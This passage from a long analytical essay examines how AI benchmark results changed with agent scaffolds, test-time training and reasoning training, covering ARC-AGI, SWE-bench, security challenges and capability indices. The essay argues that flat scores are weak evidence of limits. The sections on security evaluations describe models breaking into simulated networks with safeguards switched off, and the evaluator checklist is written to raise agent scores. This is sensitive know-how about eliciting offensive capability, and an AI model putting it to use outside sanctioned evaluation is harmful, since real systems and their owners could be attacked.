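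The 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the comparison with earlier records is weaker than the post's title suggests. Commenters pointed out that a specialised system with 34% on the private puzzles had scored 52% on the public ones, and Greenblatt agreed that he would not have claimed a record had he known. He also used over 1,000 times as much computing per puzzle as earlier entrants. One commenter said that GPT-4o's training data had included the public puzzles. ARC Prize reports that a smaller version, with 2,048 programs per puzzle, later scored 43% on the official leaderboard. The leaderboard accepted high scores only when results on public and unpublished puzzles agreed, so memorised answers probably don't explain much of the result.

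The safest comparison is between GPT-4o's score of about 5% and the same model's score of 43% or more a few months later, with its parameters unchanged. Part of what held GPT-4o back was poor vision rather than reasoning. It could not reliably read the colours in an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12, so Greenblatt also had to describe the grids to it in text.

Chollet replied that generating programs and checking each one by running it is program synthesis, a method he had long recommended. The number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length, and a language model can guide the search toward the right ones. On his account, the language model still couldn't solve the puzzles by itself, but it could when combined with a search.

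Greenblatt objected that a few thousand samples would find nothing unless the model was already proposing programs close to the right one, since random Python programs would never work. So the model had to be learning something about the rule from three examples, even if much less than a person would. He also thought that if adding a Python interpreter is enough to make a system a hybrid, then the claim that hybrids are necessary means little. A commenter defended the claim as testable, since a language model that read the puzzle as a prompt and wrote the correct grid as its answer would disprove it.

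Jeremy Berman read Greenblatt's post and wondered whether models could solve the puzzles if pushed hard enough. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs, kept the best and had the model improve on them over several generations. His method, described in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), raised the record to 53%.

Scaling up this search would have been very expensive. Greenblatt estimated that his method would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%, and he doubted that the trend would hold that far. An analyst who extrapolated from the number of attempts alone would have put the practical limit not far above 50%.

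### Training on the puzzle being solved

Test-time training addresses Chollet's complaint that models are frozen while answering. Before it answers, the system trains further on the example pairs of the puzzles it is about to solve. Developers often create more pairs by rotating the grids or swapping their colours. This training changes the model's parameters but gives the system no information that a human solver would lack. Leading teams in the 2024 competition used this method, and the best private-set score rose from 30% the previous year to 53%.

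Very small models can do surprisingly well this way. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It was trained on the puzzles themselves, including the example pairs from the test puzzles but not the test answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, lists a model with 7 million parameters that scored 45% and another with 76,000 parameters that scored between 20% and 34%.

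These systems can only solve ARC puzzles, so their scores are little evidence of general ability. They do show that earlier models didn't score poorly because they were too small, since a system with 76,000 parameters scored several times higher than GPT-4o had when it answered directly.

### o3

In December 2024 OpenAI tested its reasoning model o3 on the puzzles. Its predecessors, o1-preview and o1, had scored at most 32%. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5% (Maginative, *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*). Early estimates put the cost at about $20 per puzzle for the lower setting and thousands of dollars for the higher one.

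o3 read the grids as text and wrote out its answer grids, with no Python programs in between, which comes close to the test that Greenblatt's commenter had set. Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", in a post that Kowatek quotes.

OpenAI trained o3 on public ARC puzzles. The benchmark provides a training set for this purpose, and o3 was scored on different puzzles, so it had not seen the answers. But it had practised the format, and nobody published a score for the same model without that practice. It is therefore unknown how much of the improvement over o1 came from better reasoning and how much came from familiarity with the format.

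Most of the improvement came from the new model, not the extra attempts. Going from six attempts to 1,024 added 12 points, or about 1.6 per doubling, while o3 at the lower setting was already 43 points above the best o1 result.

### The second version

Chollet expected the successor, ARC-AGI-2, to be much harder. Maginative reports a forecast that o3 would score under 30% on it even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%. The new puzzles often combine several rules. When the foundation released them in March 2025, leading models scored in the low single digits.

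By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at about $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize, and a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% at about $30 per task. Poetiq's system drafts an answer, then repeatedly checks and revises it, extending the repair step that had helped more than Greenblatt expected. In the separate competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware, the best score was 24%, at 20 cents per task.

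A year later four teams in that competition had passed the 85% target. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entrant's system, which used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four modest graphics cards. Several agents independently write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the outputs. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

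The basic plan is still Greenblatt's, with a better model and better use of each attempt. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design, inference and training rather than to any single component. A test that adds one technique at a time could easily miss a combination like that.

### The third version, and a scaffold that forgot

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Frontier models barely scored at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

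*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the games, defines a level's score as the square of the player's efficiency, which lowers the scores of inefficient players further. If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model completes the level in 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. A score near zero can therefore mean that a model solved nothing or that it solved levels with far more actions than the human baseline.

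OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels after OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, which the official scaffold had not done, and the other used context compaction to summarise long games.

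The same change had a large effect on GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds at each level of reasoning effort. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
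| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

From medium effort upwards, the standard scores rise by 16 points, then 5, then 3. Anyone extrapolating from those scores would have predicted a ceiling in the sixties. With the adapter, the same model scored almost 100% even with no extra reasoning effort, and the run cost less at every setting. At maximum effort it also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

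ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold as a fair way to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes. This is reasonable to measure, but a model can score higher with a different scaffold, and the foundation now publishes both scores. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard scaffold with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it.

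At least part of the rise since spring came from a much better model rather than the scaffold. Under the foundation's own testing conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. How GPT-5.5 would have scored with its reasoning preserved is unknown.

### Two readings of the same record

Results on the three versions can support opposite conclusions about AI's limits. One is that new methods have overcome every plateau on these puzzles so far, so they should overcome the next one too. But each new version has also included tasks that people could do and the best models could not, which suggests that high scores on the old versions did not show general ability. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, The Decoder reported that the first two versions were effectively saturated, largely through scaffolding, and that every frontier model scored below 1% on the third.

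Part of the second pattern comes from how the tasks are chosen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, says that every version of ARC is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". As with BIG-Bench Hard, choosing tasks that current models fail guarantees low scores at the start. The gap between humans and AI was still real, since people could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for skill at puzzles.

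But the gaps have closed faster each time. The first version lasted five years and the second about one, if the standard is saturation by any system at any cost. The third lasted less than six months. Chollet was right that larger models trained and used in the old way would not solve his puzzles, and four years of scores supported this. But the scores could not show that language models themselves were limited, because search, test-time training and reasoning training had hardly been tried with them.

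High scores also need careful interpretation. Greenblatt warned in 2024 that heavy elicitation could raise ARC results without helping much on more realistic work. ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence, because the benchmark's games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than just applying known ones, according to Faisal. Models may well start near zero again, but judging by past results, a low first score would be very weak evidence of how long scores will stay low.

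## Tools and agent scaffolds in software and security tests

Sampling many answers helps only if some of them can be right. A model that hasn't seen the faulty file in a large program will rarely repair it, however many times it guesses. In early tests of software repair and computer security, models had to give a single answer without being able to explore the system or try anything, and they scored close to zero. When researchers let the same models run commands and read the results, some scores rose several-fold. Later changes to scaffolds have usually produced smaller gains.

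### The loop

An agent scaffold gives the model a task and a list of commands. The model replies with brief reasoning and one command. The scaffold runs that command and adds its output to the text the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on turns, tokens or money.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a model has to fix an equation solver. The model opens a 3,093-line file, and the scaffold shows it at most 100 lines at a time. The model writes that the program needs an extra check and replaces lines 404 to 407, then the scaffold displays the new version. If the edit had broken the file's syntax, an automatic checker would have rejected it and shown the model the error.

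The loop prevents several kinds of failure that a model cannot avoid when it gives a single answer. The model can pass arithmetic to a program instead of working it out token by token, and it can open files that were not included in the prompt. It can also run its own code, read the error messages and correct mistakes before its answer is graded.

### Letting a program do the calculation

The simplest tool is a Python interpreter. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because models did badly on them, includes arithmetic problems such as ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)). A model that reasons in writing has to get six operations right. At 95% accuracy per operation, it would reach the correct answer, −228, only about 74% of the time. If it copies the expression into Python, the interpreter does all six exactly. The model can still miscopy the expression, but calculation errors no longer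 accumulate as the expression gets longer.

Many tasks mix calculation with judgement. No short program can identify sarcastic remarks, for example, but one can count them once they have been identified. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) had a language model write a program for the whole task. Python ran the lines it could, and the model predicted the results of the others. With an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, this method scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, against 72% for written reasoning. With GPT-4 it scored 91%.

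The score was close to 100% on several tasks that are confusing in words but trivial in code. Li and colleagues also found that the method helped small models, although written reasoning often had not. That makes sense if the small models had been calculating inaccurately, because the interpreter is equally accurate whichever model calls it.

### SWE-bench from 2% to 12%

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. The average repair changes 33 lines, but the projects average 438,000 lines of code, far more than a model could read at once. A search program therefore picked the files that best matched the wording of the report, and the model wrote its repair in a single response. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the issues.

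With a limit of 27,000 tokens of code, the search program found none of the files that needed changing in almost half the cases. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of needed files that reached the model from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. An evaluator who plotted score against the amount of code in the prompt could have concluded that reading more code did not help.

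Yang and colleagues then used the same benchmark with an agent loop. The table gives the share of issues solved on the full set.

| Method | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Files found by search, single answer | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Only the code around the right lines, single answer | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| SWE-agent | 10.5% | 12.5% |

The middle row comes from a test by Jimenez and colleagues that shows the model only the code near the lines changed in the human repair, so it relies on knowing the answer. Claude 3 Opus did almost as well this way as with SWE-agent, so most of its gain from the agent may have come from finding the right code. GPT-4 gained far more from the agent than from seeing the right lines. One likely reason is that 73% of GPT-4 Turbo's single-answer repairs were so badly formed that the software could not apply them, an error that an agent can see and fix.

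Much of the gain came from giving the model a plain command line. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained issues, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% with single answers, 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% (standard error about two points) with SWE-agent's specially designed commands. SWE-agent cost about 12 times as much per solved issue as single answers. Yang and colleagues found no link between success and an issue's age, which is some evidence that the agent was not just recalling old repairs from its training data.

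Extra tools can also lower a score. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12% of tasks when the scaffold showed search results one at a time, as some programs for people do, and 15.7% with no special search command. It tended to look through every result, which used up its budget. A short list of matching files worked best. A team that had tried only the one-at-a-time tool might have concluded that the model could not use search.

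### Project Naptime

In April 2024 Meta published a set of security tests built from short, randomly generated programs with known weaknesses. In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) reported that no model did very well and that current models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. They expected scores to rise as models got better at general coding. They also noted that language models are weak at calculation and can make up for it by writing code, but models could not run code in the tests.

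Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, argued that the format made the tests unrealistically hard. Each model had to read a whole program and give one short answer, without writing out its reasoning. Their system, Project Naptime, let models reason, inspect the program, run calculations and test their ideas in up to 16 steps. An automatic check confirmed each success.

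The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores on two of the tests, where 1 is a full pass. The figures for the second test come from a rerun after Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut. Both columns for that test use the same improved method of detecting success.

| Test | Attempts | Single answers | Project Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| First | 10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| First | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
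| Second | 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Second | 10 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Second | 20 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the second test, the score for single answers levelled off at 0.32, and going from 10 to 20 attempts did not improve it. The same model scored 0.55 with tools, so the plateau was a limit of the technique.

Project Naptime's headline figures somewhat overstate the effect of the tools. The twentyfold gain on the first test compares a score of 0.05 in Meta's paper with 1.00, the best of ten attempts under different conditions. With ten attempts each, the gain was about eightfold. The headline gain on the second test, from 0.24 to 0.76, used the version with the shortcut, and the 0.24 was not GPT-4 Turbo's score.

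The scaffold did little for a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose score on the first test, with 20 attempts, rose from 0.19 to 0.21. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models struggle to chain several tool calls reliably. But part of the problem was that the prompt did not state the model's goal. Adding one sentence that did so raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, from 0.26 to 0.72.

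Glazunov and Brand thought models still had to improve substantially before they could affect a security researcher's daily work. Every test program contained a weakness, and the model knew where to send its input, whereas researchers spend much of their time deciding where to look.

### InterCode-CTF and the share due to the model

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 security puzzles at high-school level. Solvers usually have to explore and experiment, and *InterCode* (2023) notes that neither people nor agents can expect to solve most of the puzzles in a single attempt. Google DeepMind reported a score of 29% in March 2024, and another team reached 72% in September with an elaborate scaffold. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95% with a simple scaffold.

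These scores came from different models and different sets of puzzles. DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 on 81 puzzles, while the 72% score was on the full set of 100. Turtayev and colleagues used 85, after removing puzzles that required missing web pages or the ability to see images. If all 72 puzzles solved by the other team were among those 85, that team would have scored 85% on the smaller set, so the gap on the same puzzles could be as small as 10 points.

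Turtayev and colleagues also ran several OpenAI models themselves on the same 85 puzzles, which makes it possible to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

| Model | Scaffold | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 10 | 43 |
| o1-preview | Original | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o mini, with o1-preview planning | Best | 5 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | Best | 5 | 79 |
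| GPT-4o, with o1-preview planning | Best | 5 | 81 |

For GPT-4o, extra attempts in the original scaffold added 17 puzzles, and the better scaffold added 36 more with half as many attempts. Having the stronger o1-preview write the plans added two. Most of these gains therefore came from the better scaffold. But some of the rise from DeepMind's 29% came from using different models, since GPT-4 had solved 40 of the 100 puzzles in 2023 with the original scaffold.

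That original scaffold already ran in a loop, but it cut the output of each command to 500 characters, showed the model only its last five steps, and stopped after ten actions, sometimes when the agent had found the answer but not yet submitted it. Turtayev and colleagues credit their largest gain to making the model write a thought before each action. No single component they tested was essential, since the agent still solved at least 73 puzzles with any one of them removed. A more complicated method, which explored several branches at once, did no better.

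Turtayev and colleagues improved the scaffold on the same puzzles they used to score it, so 95% probably overstates how it would do on new ones. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. An agent stuck on one puzzle sometimes submitted the answer to another, and when the researchers told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of those were probably easy enough to solve at a glance. Leaked answers would have helped GPT-4o in both scaffolds, so they are unlikely to explain its rise from 26 to 79.

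### Scaffold work that gained little

METR found a much smaller effect in March 2024. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. METR first used its simplest scaffold to compare the base model with the version OpenAI had released in June 2023 after further training. It then tested the June version with other scaffolds. The best one had more tools and better prompts, and at every step it generated eight possible actions and took the one a separately trained model rated highest.

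| Model | Scaffold | Success, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | Simple | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | METR's best | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's training added 25 points, about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's scaffold work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two scores behind that gain are treated as independent, its interval runs from about −0.5 to 16.5 points. The study doesn't rule out an effect from better scaffolds, but on these tasks METR's scaffold work very probably added less than OpenAI's training.

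Much of the difference from SWE-bench probably arises because METR's simplest scaffold already let the model run commands and Python code. On SWE-bench Lite, adding a command line multiplied the score by about four, and SWE-agent's special commands then multiplied it by only 1.6. InterCode-CTF's original loop did not give the model some information it needed, so it left more room for improvement.

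METR warned that its numbers were rough. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 25 points may overstate the effect of OpenAI's training. It had also tried only some of the known techniques. Two popular scaffolds from other developers did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a low score from a widely used scaffold may understate what a model can do.

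The finding also did not hold for the next kind of model. When METR later tested OpenAI's o1, small changes to the scaffold improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

Before running the 2026 comparison on GAIA, Starace registered the prediction that stronger models would need less help from scaffolds. The first of the three scaffolds was a plain loop. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked the result, with one model filling all three roles. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out in a separate phase.

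The table gives gaps in percentage points and excludes runs that the software defect spoiled. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, compares only the two scaffolds that had planners. Those two had identical tools.

| Model | All three, easier level | All three, harder level | Same tools, harder level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 3 |
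| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Among the Claude models, the prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. Starace concludes that the effect of scaffolds does not reliably shrink as models improve.

But the last column suggests that strong models may still depend on having suitable tools, even if they no longer need much help organising their work. Nearly all of Opus's 28-point gap is between the plain loop, which had a web browser, and the other two scaffolds, which had a search tool instead. Those two had the same tools, and Opus scored almost the same in both, while Haiku's score roughly halved in the one that made it follow a plan fixed in advance. Gemini's 11-point gap fits this reading less well. The defect also spoiled about a fifth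 of Opus's runs in the two scaffolds with the search tool, and every model ran with its reasoning mode off, so the study cannot settle the question for models as people normally use them.

### Recent gains from the models themselves

In the newest security tests, replacing the model has made more difference than any reported scaffold change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top tier, so the success rates don't indicate whether the newer model came closer to solving one.

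In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in.

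GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test's target in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The difference came from the models, unless the institute gave the older model a much worse scaffold, which seems unlikely in a direct comparison. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

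The result is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and still failed, so they do not explain the gap between the models.

The effects of the scaffold and the model are hard to separate completely, and AISI said in its earlier work on token budgets that it could not do so precisely. Newer models make better use of long runs, so a scaffold feature that was useless a year ago, such as a very high turn limit, may now be worth testing again.

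### What to try before calling an agent's score flat

The list below starts with the checks that take the least effort, followed by the changes that have produced the largest gains. Evaluators should make these changes on separate practice tasks, as the SWE-agent team did, or the final score will partly reflect tuning to the test.

1. Read the failed runs. Look for output that the scaffold cut short, commands it could not interpret, missing software, and answers that the model found but never submitted.
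2. Check that the prompt states the goal, and that the model can run commands, execute code and test its own work. If it couldn't do these things before, the old score says very little about its ceiling.
3. Repair the interface. Show the model its full history where it fits, and give it short, clear error messages. On InterCode-CTF, enforcing a fixed format for the model's replies was worth eight puzzles out of 85, more than any other single component of the scaffold.
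4. Allow several independent attempts and a larger token budget.
5. Run a second scaffold that somebody else designed, preferably the one the model's developer uses. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench this way.
6. Add separate planners, raters or branching search. These take more work and have had mixed results, including METR's 8 points and no gain at all from branching on InterCode-CTF.

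If the score is still flat, the next step is to test a stronger model in the same scaffold. A clear rise would show that neither the tasks nor the scaffold made progress impossible, so a limit in the older model would be more likely. No rise would be harder to interpret, because the scaffold may suit neither model.

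## Reasoning training and the slowdown reported in 2024

A scaffold can only draw on what training has put into the model, and in late 2024 news reports said that larger training runs were adding less than earlier ones had. Some readers concluded that AI progress was about to level off. Scores then rose faster than before, largely because developers had begun training models in a different way. In 2026, progress from the older kind of training sped up as well.

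### The case for a slowdown

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Until 2024, pretraining used most of the computing, and much of the progress had come from scaling it up.

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a conference talk that December, he said pretraining "as we know it" would "unquestionably end".

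His main argument was that computing power keeps growing, but there is only one internet to supply training data, and developers had already used much of its good text. The other argument was about diminishing returns from compute. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had found that loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors, falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so each further cut of 11% takes ten times as much compute as the last.

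Sutskever predicted an end only to pretraining, and he named agents, synthetic data and more computing at answer time as possible successors. Many people who repeated his prediction left out that it was about one technique and not AI progress as a whole. Caputo (2025) kept that distinction in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He wrote that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning instead, which was a problem for laws that assume bigger training runs make more capable models.

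OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at 30 times GPT-4o's price per input token. It was better than GPT-4o, but smaller models that OpenAI had trained to reason beat it easily at mathematics and science. Many people thought this confirmed the 2024 reports of a slowdown.

### How a model learns to reason

OpenAI had introduced the first of those reasoning models, o1-preview, in September 2024, but published little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a method of its own in January 2025 and released the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It began with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with no worked examples of reasoning. The procedure repeats these steps:

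1. Put a question with a known answer into a prompt that asks the model to write its reasoning and then its answer.
2. Sample a group of responses to that question.
3. Have a program check each final answer, by comparing it with the known result or by running tests on code. A correct answer earns a reward. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to the format.
4. Compare each response's reward with the average for its group.
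5. Adjust the model's parameters so that the better responses become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The fourth step uses the formula

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where rᵢ is the reward for response i and Aᵢ sets how strongly training reinforces it. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right, and each right answer earns 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When the model has improved and 12 of the 16 are right, the right ones get only +0.58. Rare successes therefore get the strongest push.

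The method needs a model that already gets some answers right. If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, a group of 16 contains at least one success only 28% of the time.

DeepSeek tracked progress using problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes checking easy and lucky guesses rare. The table gives the figures OpenAI and DeepSeek published.

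| Model | One answer | Majority of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36.7% | – |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, before training | 15.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after training | 71.0% | 86.7% |

During training, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model began to recheck its steps, abandon failing approaches and try others. DeepSeek did not reward any of this directly, since rewards depended only on the final answer and the format. But longer, more careful reasoning reached the right answer more often, so training reinforced it.

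The rise from 15.6% somewhat overstates the benefit of reasoning training, because a base model is a weak starting point. DeepSeek-V3, the chat version of the same base model, scored 39.2%, although DeepSeek had trained it partly on the output of an early reasoning model. The AIME problems had also been public for months, so some may have been in the pretraining data. That would have helped the model both before and after reasoning training, so it is unlikely to explain the 55-point gain.

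Other developers got similar results. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 without copying the reasoning of another company's model. The model's scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training, over many thousands of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore also has diminishing returns per step, but in early 2025 developers were still near the start of that curve.

### Why prompting had not found it

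R1-Zero's prompt, which was the same before and after training, included an instruction to reason before answering, so the 15.6% scored before training already reflected written reasoning. Majority voting had added 17 points to Minerva's score on the MATH benchmark, but it added only 4 to GPT-4o's score on AIME.

The step-by-step prompts of 2022 had shown that models could write a short solution, but not that a model could continue one for thousands of tokens while noticing and correcting its own mistakes. A team testing GPT-4o in mid-2024 could have tried every well-known prompt, added voting, found that the AIME score barely improved, and reported in good faith that elicitation had failed. The team would have been right about prompts and voting, but it would not have tested techniques that required training.

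Researchers still dispute whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones reliably. In either case, scores from prompting alone had been a poor guide to what the same base model could do after a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning.

### The break in the capability indices

A single examination cannot show whether AI progress as a whole sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks on one scale, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

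score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

σ is the logistic function from the time-horizon formula, C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Models tested only on hard benchmarks can be placed on the same scale as models tested only on easy ones, provided results from other models link the benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

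Epoch AI reports that since September 2024 the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The cleanest comparison is between two DeepSeek models that share a base model. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 and DeepSeek-R1, the finished product that followed R1-Zero, scored 139.7, with uncertainty ranges that do not overlap. The change in post-training therefore added 6.6 points, more than a year's progress for models without reasoning training.

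GPT-4.5's score on the index was also roughly in line with the earlier trend. From GPT-4 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score without reasoning training had risen by about 5 points a year. Extending that line to February 2025 gives about 136, and GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored 137.6. It disappointed people mainly because reasoning training had already produced a better result, with o1 scoring 142.7.

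Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and compared their forecasts with later scores. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The best forecasts came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

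The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts and no outside tools, and the record includes only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI also points out that the three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically. The evidence for a general acceleration is therefore weaker than the evidence for one in those two fields.

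Another analysis by Epoch AI puts the break in the index in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Part of this gap could come from the fit if it requires the two lines to meet, because it then cannot show a jump. Suppose reasoning models brought a sudden gain of 3 points in September, and the pace then rose from 8 points a year to 15, the rates Epoch AI reports for before and after the break. The fit would extend the steeper line backwards until it crossed the older one, 3 / (15 − 8) = 0.43 years earlier, in April.

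But progress also sped up among models without reasoning training. Their best score rose by little more than one point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5. This comparison is rough because the estimate for GPT-4 has a range of about 9 points. Still, the timing suggests that reasoning training was not the only cause of the faster progress.

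Scores have since risen sharply on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest part, whose research-level problems can take specialists days or weeks. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, ten months after the first reasoning model. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI credits advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. A curve fitted to scores as low as those of 2025 could not have reliably shown where they would level off.

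### A break for each laboratory

The best score at any time belongs to whichever company is ahead, so a change of leader can look like a change in the whole field. In a late-2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, a pseudonymous writer separates the index by company. In this breakdown, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's showed no break that year but roughly doubled in late 2025.

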